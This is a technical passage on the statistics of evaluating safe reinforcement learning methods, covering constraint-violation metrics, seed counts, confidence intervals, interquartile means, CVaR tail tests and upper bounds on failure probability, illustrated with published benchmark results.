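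The share of pairs within the limit prevents such offsets but ignores the size of each violation. The fixed multiplier and the PID variant tie at nine of 16, but the PID variant's average clipped excess is more than three times as large. Together, the share and the clipped excess show how often a method breaks its limits and by how much, and neither improves when an algorithm lowers its cost further below a limit it already meets. But adding very loose limits to the sweep would make both numbers look better, as adding easy episodes does.

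A researcher can avoid most of these choices by plotting cost against the limit, with a diagonal line where the two are equal, and plotting return against the limit beside it. The cost curve stays on or below the diagonal if a method obeys its limit, and is flat if the method ignores it. On Goal, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose from 9.1 to 25.5 as the limit rose from 10 to 25, so it followed the diagonal closely. The PID variant's cost rose only from 27.5 to 30.8, which suggests that the limit had little effect on it. A mean over the two limits would show that the PID variant was unsafe, but not how little its cost changed with the limit. However, two points give only a crude curve, and a violation could lie between them. With dozens of tasks, readers also need a summary shorter than a page of plots.

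One way to condense a return curve is to measure the area under it, giving no credit where the method exceeds the limit:

$$A = \frac{1}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}} \int_{d_{\min}}^{d_{\max}} R(d)\,\mathbf{1}[C(d) \le d]\;\mathrm{d}d .$$

Here $R(d)$ and $C(d)$ are the return and cost after training at limit $d$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the method met the limit and 0 otherwise. The score is the average safe return over the whole range, but it depends on how the limits are spaced. If straight lines connect the results at limits of 20, 40 and 80, those results get weights of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, whereas a plain average weights them equally. A benchmark that uses an area has to fix the range, spacing and axis scale in advance. A logarithmic axis would stop the loose limits from dominating.

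Researchers in multi-objective optimisation often use the hypervolume, which measures the area that a set of policies covers on a plot of return against cost. Suppose an algorithm produces one policy with a cost of 19 and a return of 10, and another with a cost of 38 and a return of 16. With a reference corner at cost 40 and return 0, the first policy covers the strip from 19 to 38 at a height of 10, and the second covers the strip from 38 to 40 at a height of 16. The hypervolume is $190 + 32 = 222$. Moving the corner to a cost of 80 raises the hypervolume to 862, so scores are comparable only if they use the same corner.

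A more serious drawback for safety is that hypervolume does not depend on which limit each policy was supposed to meet. If the algorithm produces the lower-cost policy at a limit of 20 and the other at 40, it meets both limits. If it produces them the other way round, its cost at the limit of 20 is nearly double that limit, but the hypervolume is still 222. Spoor and colleagues observed a milder version of this, in which many trained agents missed the intended cost but still landed close to the frontier. These agents had found an efficient trade-off at the wrong level of safety, and that efficiency would still raise the hypervolume. An operator who needs a cost below 20 has to check the cost the algorithm achieved when the limit was set to 20.

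## Repeated training runs and statistical uncertainty

One training run is not enough to check that cost. Two runs with the same code, task and limit can produce quite different policies if their seeds differ. Repeated runs show how much the outcome varies and how often training fails, which matters to anyone who will train an agent once and then use it.

Agreeing on a standard set of seeds would not solve the problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out that fixed seeds may favour some algorithms, and that results on them don't show whether an algorithm would do as well with other seeds. They also trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each hundred, as if every set were a separate study. The median score across games, the usual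 summary, varied so much between sets that estimating it precisely would take 50 to 100 runs per game. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five. Over the full 100 runs, two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, appeared to rank in the opposite order from their published scores.

### From a grid of runs to a summary

Few researchers can afford 100 runs per task, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend ways to learn more from three to ten. They start from a grid of scores $x_{m,n}$, one for run $n$ on task $m$, with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task. Rescaling puts the tasks on a common scale. For Atari games, 0 is the score of a random player and 1 that of an average human. A small invented grid shows how the summaries work:

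| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Task B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The mean of 1.0 suggests human-level play, but five of the eight runs score below 1, and the single score of 3.0 raises the mean. Similarly, two of the Atari algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues re-examined had normalised scores above 50 on one game, and that game dominated both algorithms' means.

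The interquartile mean reduces the influence of such outliers. It pools all $MN$ scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. In the example it is the average of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which is 0.8. The median resists outliers even better, but it doesn't change if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the tasks, and it needs more runs. In tests where one algorithm was better than another by construction, the median needed about 25 runs per game to reliably show a 25% improvement and about 100 to show a 10% improvement, far more than the interquartile mean needed.

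The optimality gap measures how far runs fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1:

$$\text{optimality gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \gamma - x_{m,n}).$$

Scores above the target count as zero, so they can't compensate for scores below it. The example has an optimality gap of 0.26.

A performance profile shows the whole set of scores as a curve. For each score level $\tau$, it gives the fraction of runs above that level:

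$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

In the example, the curve starts at 100%, passes through 50% at a score of 0.8, and stays at 12.5% between 1.1 and 3.0 because of the one outlier. A single run can change the height of the curve by at most $1/MN$.

To compare two algorithms $X$ and $Y$, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of $X$ beats a run of $Y$ on a randomly chosen task:

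$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > Y_m).$$

If a rival algorithm scored 0.8 in every run, the algorithm in the example would beat it in three of four runs on Task A and one of four on Task B. The probability of improvement would therefore be 50%, regardless of the size of each win.

All of these summaries would change with new seeds, and the stratified bootstrap estimates by how much. A program draws $N$ runs at random from each task's row, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the summary for this new grid. One draw might give 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 on Task A and 0.5, 0.6, 3.0 and 3.0 on Task B, with an interquartile mean of 0.875. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. "Stratified" refers to drawing within each task, which stops a resample from containing mostly easy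 tasks. The interval therefore describes how the summary might vary with new seeds on the same tasks, not how it might vary with different tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm. The intervals worked well with ten runs per task but were too narrow with three. Resampling only reuses observed outcomes, so if training fails one time in ten but none of the three runs failed, the interval does not account for the possibility of failure.

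Applying these methods to published results cast doubt on many claimed improvements. On a set of six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their papers claimed to beat. On Procgen, a suite of 16 video games, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of outperforming a predecessor it had supposedly improved upon.

### How many seeds are enough?

Tomilin and colleagues repeated this kind of check for safe reinforcement learning. They trained all eight CRAX algorithms with 20 seeds on the eight Level 1 tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the first two seeds, the first three, and so on. On average, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it only slowly, so they chose ten for their main comparison.

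The pattern roughly matches the standard formula. For $N$ runs with standard deviation $s$, the t-interval for the mean has half-width $t_{N-1}\,s/\sqrt{N}$, where the multiplier $t_{N-1}$ is larger for small samples because $s$ is itself uncertain. The half-width is about $9.0s$ for two runs, $2.5s$ for three, $1.2s$ for five, $0.7s$ for ten and $0.5s$ for twenty.

The averages don't show how much the half-width differs between tasks. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, where training occasionally fails to produce a useful policy. These percentages combine reward and cost, so they are only a rough guide to cost. But if a method had a mean cost of 20 with a half-width of 30%, its interval would run from 14 to 26, so its mean cost wouldn't be clearly below a limit of 25.

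A few seeds can also give false confidence. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and later ones did not. A researcher could not have known from the three-seed results alone that more runs were needed. Adding seeds until the interval is narrow is therefore risky, since this tends to end the experiment when runs agree by chance.

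### A narrow interval can hide a wide spread

Confidence intervals for the mean show the uncertainty in an algorithm's average, but someone who trains a single agent needs to know how far one run might be from that average. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. The standard error of a mean shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with 100 runs it is a tenth of the standard deviation, but adding runs doesn't reduce the variation between them.

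In one study, researchers trained PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed. The confidence interval for the interquartile mean covered only a small part of the range of results. Even the mean plus or minus one standard deviation missed the failed runs, because they formed a separate group from the successful ones. Across all the results, a normality test found a significant departure from a bell curve in about 68%.

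Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure based on percentiles instead. They take the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the runs and divide by the range of possible returns on the task:

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{q_{95} - q_{5}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} .$$

Where the range of possible returns is unknown, they use the lowest and highest from their experiments. On 21 tasks, the average spread was 29% for PPO, 20% for soft actor-critic and 12% for TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. They left out another 27 tasks because at least one algorithm did badly even in its better runs, and runs that all fail have a low spread. Spread, like cost, therefore has to be reported alongside the return.

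The measure needs some adjustment for safety because it treats unusually safe and unusually dangerous runs as equally undesirable, whereas an operator cares mainly about high-cost runs. The 95th percentile of run cost, or the cost of the worst run, is more useful. Both are imprecise when there are few runs. With ten runs, the 95th percentile lies between the costs of the two worst runs and depends almost entirely on them.

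The fraction of unsafe runs is just as hard to estimate. If all ten runs are safe, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, since an algorithm with that rate has a 5% chance of producing ten safe runs ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). The upper bound is 63% if all of three runs are safe, and 14% if all of twenty are.

### Trimming the runs that matter

The interquartile mean suits return because a very high score usually reflects one unusual game or a lucky run. A very high cost is a failure, and often the very thing the experiment is supposed to detect. Suppose eight runs of an algorithm end with costs of

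$$5,\ 5,\ 5,\ 5,\ 6,\ 6,\ 200,\ 300.$$

The eight runs have costs of 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 200 and 300, with a mean of 66.5. Dropping the two lowest and two highest leaves 5, 5, 6 and 6, so the interquartile mean is 5.5. This fairly describes a typical run, but a quarter of the runs exceed the cost limit of 25, by 175 and 275. The interquartile mean would be the same if those two runs had costs of 6 or 6,000.

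A bootstrap interval would give some warning here. In about a third of the resamples, the two bad runs appear three or more times in total, so at least one copy remains after trimming, and the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 151. This warning disappears when failures are rarer and there are more runs. If ten of 100 runs are bad, a resample almost never contains more than 25 bad runs, so the interquartile mean stays low and its interval is narrow. Adding more runs then narrows the interval further, which makes the misleading mean look more certain.

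Pooling runs across tasks makes this worse. If every run fails on two of eight tasks, those runs make up a quarter of the pooled results. If they also have the highest costs, the interquartile mean excludes both tasks completely.

Recent papers also apply the interquartile mean to cost. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose two algorithms that reduce an agent's credit for later rewards each time it violates a constraint. They summarise eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks by the interquartile mean of reward and of cost, and conclude that one of the algorithms, VT-MPO, has the best overall trade-off. These means describe typical runs but can hide serious violations on one or two tasks. The researchers also discuss individual tasks, and report that in one test on CarButton their other algorithm, AS-SAC,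 either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses the interquartile mean more carefully. It studies walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot is about to lose its balance, and counts the falls during training before an agent reaches a target reward. The plots show the interquartile mean over the seeds that reached the target, so if eight of ten do, the plotted value depends on only the middle four. But the paper also prints the number of successful seeds beside each point, calculates a lower bound that includes the unsuccessful ones, and gives the mean and standard deviation over every seed in its tables, so readers can see when trimming has changed the result.

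OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a documentation page for the software library that Spoor and colleagues used for their experiments, uses a different kind of filter. Its plots show the distribution of episodic rewards and costs during training for several algorithms, over five seeds. According to the captions, the plots leave out data points over three standard deviations. The page also proposes judging algorithms partly by "Extremes", which it defines as the maximum constraint violation. These choices conflict because the filter removes the most extreme violations first.

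A short calculation shows how much such a filter can remove. Suppose a fraction $p$ of episodes cost $L$ and the rest cost nothing. The mean is $pL$ and the standard deviation is $L\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a bad episode lies

$$\frac{L - pL}{L\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. This is more than three whenever $p$ is below 10%, whatever the value of $L$. If the filter ran on the invented policy with 98 episodes at 0 and two at 1,000, it would delete both disasters and leave a maximum cost of zero. Real cost distributions are less clear-cut, and OmniSafe does not state how many points the filter removed, so its effect on the published plots is unknown.

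The other tools carry over to cost better than the interquartile mean does. The natural counterpart of the optimality gap is the average of $\max(0,\ C_{m,n}/d - 1)$, where $C_{m,n}$ is the mean episodic cost of run $n$ on task $m$. This is excess cost divided by the limit, clipped at zero for each run. A performance profile of cost shows the fraction of runs above each level. Its height at $d$ is the fraction of runs over the limit, and its tail shows how far the worst runs exceed it. For the eight runs above, the profile is 25% for costs from 6 up to 200, then 12.5% up to 300. The stratified bootstrap can provide an interval for any of these quantities, but it cannot account for kinds of failure that did not occur in any run.

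If the probability of improvement is computed from raw costs, a run with a cost of 10 counts as a win over a run with a cost of 20, even though both are safe at a limit of 25. Comparing excess costs, with ties counted as half a win, avoids this, but it still treats an excess of 1 and an excess of 1,000 as the same loss against a safe run.

### Is a mean cost of 24.85 safe?

Most benchmark tables call a method safe if its mean cost is within the limit. The mean is an estimate, so the label may be wrong, and tables rarely report its error rate. Two results from the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, at a cost limit of 25 with ten seeds per setting, show why this uncertainty matters. PointButton1 and PointGoal1 are the Safety-Gymnasium names for the Button and Goal tasks.

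| Task and method | Mean cost ± standard deviation | Label | 95% t-interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1, PID variant | 24.85 ± 8.39 | Safe | 18.8 to 30.9 |
| PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian | 25.52 ± 0.56 | Unsafe | 25.1 to 25.9 |

For the first row, the standard error is $8.39/\sqrt{10} = 2.65$. With ten runs, the multiplier $t_9$ is 2.26, so the 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 6.0. The data are compatible with a true mean well below or well above the limit of 25, so they do not support the label "safe". If the true mean and standard deviation were equal to the reported values, it would take about 8,500 runs to show with 95% confidence that the mean is below the limit.

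PPO-Lagrangian's violation on PointGoal1 is well established, because the whole interval lies above the limit, but it is tiny. If run costs were normally distributed, about one PPO-Lagrangian run in twenty would have a cost above 26.4, and about one PID run in twenty on PointButton1 would have a cost above 38.7. An operator could well prefer PPO-Lagrangian, even though it is the method labelled unsafe. The two results come from different tasks, so the comparison only illustrates how the labels work.

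The calculation assumes that the published standard deviations describe variation between seeds, as the caption of the results table indicates. However, a caption in the supplement describes them as standard deviations over the last 5% of training steps, which would change what the intervals mean. The formula also assumes that run costs are not too skewed, which is doubtful for some results. For example, the fixed multiplier on HalfCheetah had a cost of 284 ± 428. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies strong skew.

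With those reservations, the same calculation is possible for all 48 mean costs in the table, from three methods at 16 task-limit pairs each.

| Method | Mean within the limit | Interval wholly below | Interval contains the limit | Interval wholly above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 9 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| PID variant | 9 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

In 29 of the 48 cases, ten seeds are not enough to tell which side of the limit the true mean is on. The order of the methods also changes when only means clearly within the limit are counted. PPO-Lagrangian has the most means within the limit but the fewest clearly within it. The fixed multiplier has the most clearly within it, mainly because its costs are very low at the strict velocity limits. Spoor and colleagues draw a related conclusion from the size of the standard deviations, that a method which does well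 on average may still produce individual runs that violate the constraint.

### Methods that sit on the limit

PPO-Lagrangian does poorly in the second column because its changing multiplier pushes cost towards $d$ from either side wherever the limit restricts the agent. This is ideal for return, since a lower cost usually means less reward.

Now suppose a method does this perfectly, so its true mean cost is exactly 25 and it satisfies the constraint. Its measured mean will still be slightly above 25 in about half of all experiments, so a strict comparison will label it unsafe about half the time. Additional seeds make the deviations smaller, but the measured mean remains as likely to be above 25 as below it. Over eight tasks, such a method would get an average safe percentage of 50% and have a 1 in 256 chance of being labelled safe on every task.

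When costs are skewed, a method with rare catastrophic runs can receive the label "safe" more often than a steady method with the same true mean. If a method's cost is usually slightly below 25 and occasionally far higher, most small experiments contain few or no catastrophic runs, so their average tends to fall below the true mean.

A tolerance is the simplest remedy. If a benchmark accepts measured means up to 5% over the limit, the threshold rises from 25 to 26.25. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 2.3, as PPO-Lagrangian had on PointButton1, a method whose true mean is 25 would pass about 96% of the time. With the PID variant's standard deviation of 8.39, it would pass only 68% of the time, so the same tolerance helps steady methods more than erratic ones. A method with a true mean of 26.25 would now pass only about half the time, as a method with a true mean of 25 did before.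 A researcher who knows the tolerance can also train with a limit of 26. A tolerance is reasonable if a 5% violation does no harm, but then it is part of the safety requirement, and the benchmark's designers should choose it before they see any results.

Another approach is to require evidence. A one-sided 95% upper bound shows that the mean is within the limit if

$$\bar C + t_{0.95,\,N-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} \le d ,$$

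where $\bar C$ is the average cost over the $N$ runs. For ten runs this means that the average plus $0.58s$ has to be at most $d$. The bound is one-sided because a cost far below the limit is no reason to withhold the label. It is slightly easier to meet than the two-sided interval, and adds one case to PPO-Lagrangian's two, on Circle at a limit of 25, where the upper bound is 24.4. For the PID variant on PointButton1 the upper bound is 29.7.

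If a method counts as safe until someone proves a violation, researchers benefit from running few seeds, because an interval based on two runs is so wide that it almost always contains the limit. If the interval's upper bound must instead be within the limit, more runs and steadier training both make it easier to pass. But a method whose true mean cost is exactly $d$ will then fail 95% of the time, however many runs it has. To pass 90% of the time with ten runs and a standard deviation of 2.3, a method needs a true mean about 2.3 below the limit.

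For much the same reason, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. This margin lowers return, especially where return falls sharply as the limit tightens, but it is worthwhile when a violation would be serious. For a benchmark that compares how accurately algorithms meet a target, reporting the mean cost with its interval gives more information than either label. Agarwal and colleagues likewise recommend reporting returns with intervals, and advise against significance tests because they reduce the evidence to a yes or no.

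### Many tasks at once

One-sided bounds have a 5% error rate on each task, so a false pass becomes more likely as the number of tasks grows. A method whose true mean is just over the limit on all 24 CRAX combinations would pass on 1.2 of them by luck on average, and the chance of at least one false pass is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%. A paper that highlights the tasks on which its method is "proven safe" therefore needs a stricter standard for each task. The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of tasks. Here, that lowers it to about 0.2% and, with ten runs, roughly doubles the multiplier $t$ from 1.8 to 3.8.

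The claim that a method is safe on every task needs no such correction. Making it falsely requires the method to pass the test on a task where it is unsafe, and the chance of this is at most 5%. But safe methods often fail on at least one task. A safe method with a 90% chance of passing on each task has only an 8% chance of passing on all 24. Designers who want to certify whole suites would need either many more seeds per task or methods that stay well inside their limits.

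### Tuning on the seeds that appear in the paper

All these calculations assume that the researcher chose the method and its settings before seeing the reported runs. Often researchers use the same runs to make that choice and to report results. Suppose someone tries ten settings with ten seeds each, and every setting has a true mean cost of 27 and a standard deviation of 8.39. The chance that at least one setting has a measured mean below 25 is 92%, and the lowest measured mean is about 22.9 on average. An interval calculated from that setting's runs alone would not account for its selection from the ten.

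The CRAX hyperparameter sweeps suggest that safe reinforcement learning is especially prone to this. Tomilin and colleagues found that cost stayed close to the limit in most configurations of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID variant and FOCOPS. Return depended strongly on general training settings and much less on those specific to safety. For example, the smaller clip range that tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push also raised the returns of the PID variant and P3O to about 81. They conclude that the safety of these methods is robust to the choice of settings. This makes large violations less of a concern, but with costs so close to the limit of 25, chance often decides which configurations land just under it. A researcher who then picks the highest return among those configurations is likely to get one whose true cost is a little higher than measured.

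Training the chosen setting again with fresh seeds removes this bias. Spoor and colleagues did something similar when they picked fixed multipliers from their sweep and trained each one in new runs. For a target cost of 25, the new runs gave costs of 4.75 on Circle, 25.48 on Goal, 14.11 on Button and 28.05 on Push. They attribute the deviations to the smoothing of their frontiers, and noise in the original sweep may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the sweep predicted costs poorly on three of the four tasks, which could not have been discovered without the second set of runs.

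Choosing when to stop training introduces the same bias. Milosevic and colleagues evaluated simulated humanoids every 200,000 steps over runs of 100 million steps, and reported each method at the step where its mean over three seeds was highest. They measured how closely the gait resembled a human's, not cost, and treated both methods alike. Even so, the best of 500 evaluations overstates what a method would achieve at a step chosen in advance, and the overstatement is larger for methods whose scores fluctuate more. In the Atari study, Agarwal and colleagues found that a similar practice had reversed a comparison between two algorithms, CURL and DER. CURL appeared better because its paper reported maximum scores from training, but DER scored far higher when they evaluated it the same way.

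## Tests of finished policies

Each extra seed requires a whole training run, but test episodes take little compute. Once training ends, a researcher can freeze the policy and run it for hundreds or thousands of new episodes. Because the policy no longer changes, the costs of these episodes all come from the same distribution. With enough episodes, the researcher can see how bad the worst ones are and how often the policy fails.

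### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming ran such a test with five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, at a cost limit of 25. After one million training steps, each policy ran for 100 episodes, taking its average action at each step instead of drawing one at random. All policies for a task ran on the same 100 layouts.

The table gives averages over the runs. The CVaR column is the mean cost of the ten worst episodes. The last column is the mean cost of the other 90 episodes, calculated from the two columns before it. SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic.

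| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Mean of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
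| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

No row is safe in the tail. The worst tenth of episodes costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

CPO on PointGoal1, with a mean cost of 19, is the only row that a conventional table would label safe. Its ten worst episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost, and the other 90 average about 6. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms. Those three average a cost of 40 or more even in their ordinary episodes, so the mean is enough to show the violation, and CVaR adds only how bad the worst episodes are.

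The nine rows come from only 25 trained policies and cover nine of the fifteen combinations of algorithm and task. The highest CVaR, 455, comes from a single run. The policies trained for a tenth of the steps that Ray and colleagues used for the same kind of robot, so some might have improved with more training.

### Where tighter constraints helped

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to shorten the tail on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with four kinds of stricter constraint:

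- Feasibility gating predicts which states lead to a violation and pursues reward only in the others.
- Budget as state tells the agent how much of its cost limit remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the agent has overspent.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier according to the costliest recent episodes instead of the mean.
- A quantile critic predicts a range of possible future costs for each action and penalises the upper end.

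None of the policies tested after the 38 training runs, one per configuration, was safe in the tail. As the constraints tightened on PointGoal1, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

These policies were worse than a motionless robot, which also has a return of zero in PointGoal1 but normally incurs no cost. Policies with a safe tail therefore almost certainly exist, but training did not find even this trivial one. Part of the trouble for the tail-driven Lagrangian may be that its multiplier depended on the worst tenth of the last ten training episodes, which is a single episode, so one unlucky layout could change the multiplier sharply.

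Results on the locomotion tasks were much better. The next comparison includes OQ-SAC, a variant of soft actor-critic that penalises the tail of the predicted cost distribution and steers exploration towards promising actions. A method counts as safe on a task only if its CVaR is within the limit of 25 in every run. Most entries are averages over three runs.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian CVaR |
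|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 (safe) | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 (safe) | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 (safe) | 2,909 | 6.1 (safe) | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 (safe) | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
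| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

Each locomotion task has at least one safe method, but no navigation task does. On PointPush1, two more policies look safe by their mean costs, which were 20 for OQ-SAC and 8 for SAC-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming report that OQ-SAC's CVaR on this task was 10.2 times its mean. The ratio can't exceed 10, so the excess must come from rounding, but a ratio this close to the maximum means that nearly all of the cost fell in the ten worst episodes.

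Locomotion can be made safe without the new method. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, OQ-SAC stayed safe in every run with either of its two main components removed, and on Hopper both reduced versions earned more reward than the full one. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also produced safe tails on these two tasks when its training limit was 10 or 5 instead of 25, though with only one seed each. This supports the idea, raised by Spoor and colleagues, of training with a stricter limit than the one the policy must meet.

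Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can have a safe tail and a good return only if episodes that are both safe and successful are common. In a test of 200 episodes per policy, all of OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah episodes were within the limit, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. They acknowledge that this describes the difference between the tasks but doesn't explain it. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so any other difference between the two task families could explain the results.

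They tried to separate the two by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training one OQ-SAC policy for each number:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

More hazards generally meant a longer tail, but the two-hazard policy failed to learn the task, which shows how little can be concluded from a single seed. Its results are still useful as a measured example of two metrics giving opposite rankings. It broke the limit less often than the one-hazard policy, yet its CVaR is almost three times as high. Its ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162. Four of them were within the limit and account for at most 100 of that total, so the six violations averaged at least 177.

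### How precisely ten episodes measure a tail

With 100 test episodes, the CVaR estimate averages only ten numbers, and a different set of layouts would give ten different ones. For $n$ episodes and a tail fraction $\alpha$, its standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - v)^2}{\alpha n}},$$

where $v$ is the cost at which the tail begins and $s$ is the standard deviation of costs within it. The first term comes from the spread of the worst episodes, and the second from uncertainty about which episodes belong among them. In an invented case where the worst tenth starts at a cost of 60, averages 130 and has a standard deviation of 70, the standard error for 100 episodes is about 30. Reducing it to 10 takes about 930 episodes.

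An error of 30 doesn't change the main finding in navigation, where most tails are hundreds of units over the limit, but it matters for results near the limit. OQ-SAC wasn't labeled "safe" on Walker2d because one of its five runs had a CVaR of 28.3. That run's ten worst episodes had 283 unsafe steps in total, 33 more than the 250 allowed, in a test of up to 100,000 steps.

Using the same layouts for every policy makes comparisons fairer, because no policy gets an easier set. But any sampling error in the layouts then affects every policy. If none of the 100 layouts is very hard, every policy's tail looks too short, and adding training runs doesn't correct this.

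A study also needs to use the same tail fraction throughout. In *SHAPO*, a method for safer learning, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) report the 95th percentile of episodic cost for Ant but the 80th for Walker2d, because the 95th stayed near one for Walker2d. They disclose the change, but readers can't compare the two tails, and the 80th percentile doesn't show how high costs were in the worst fifth of Walker2d episodes.

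### Bounding the chance of failure

Suppose a policy completes $n$ test episodes and never exceeds its cost limit. The observed violation rate is zero, but the true probability of a violation, $p$, may not be. If the episodes are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

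A policy that fails more often than this would get through the test less than 5% of the time.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound is close to $3/n$, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many episodes. It comes from the same formula that gave 26% for ten safe training runs, applied to episodes instead of runs.

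The bound also shows that a measured CVaR of zero guarantees little. OQ-SAC's policies on HalfCheetah had no recorded cost in 100 episodes each, but at 95% confidence, up to 2.95% of any one policy's episodes could still have some cost. If each of those episodes had the maximum cost of 1,000, the policy's true CVaR would be 295. Nothing suggests that episodes with such high costs happen on HalfCheetah, but showing with 95% confidence that a policy's CVaR is at most 25, without further assumptions, would take 1,197 episodes without any cost.

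*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) builds this calculation into a software testing tool. The user sets the highest acceptable failure probability, and the tool repeats a test up to the required number of times, stopping at the first failure. The paper evaluates the tool on policies trained for two small grid games, one on slippery ice and one beside a cliff, with failure rates estimated from 100,000 runs. In three cases the policy failed more often than the permitted 0.1%, at estimated rates of 0.2%, 0.7% and 6%, and the tool detected this in at least 99 of 100 attempts. In two other cases the tool reported no failure, and the estimated failure rate was zero to three decimal places.

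Stopping at the first failure is harsh on policies that do meet the requirement. If the limit is 1% and a policy fails in 0.5% of episodes, a test of 299 episodes will reject it 78% of the time. An evaluator who can tolerate some failures needs a bound for any number of them. The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning. After $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, it is the value of $p$ that solves

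$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05 .$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer. One failure in 100 episodes gives a bound of 4.7%, five failures give 10.2%, and ten give 16.4%. The formula doesn't rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when failures are rare.

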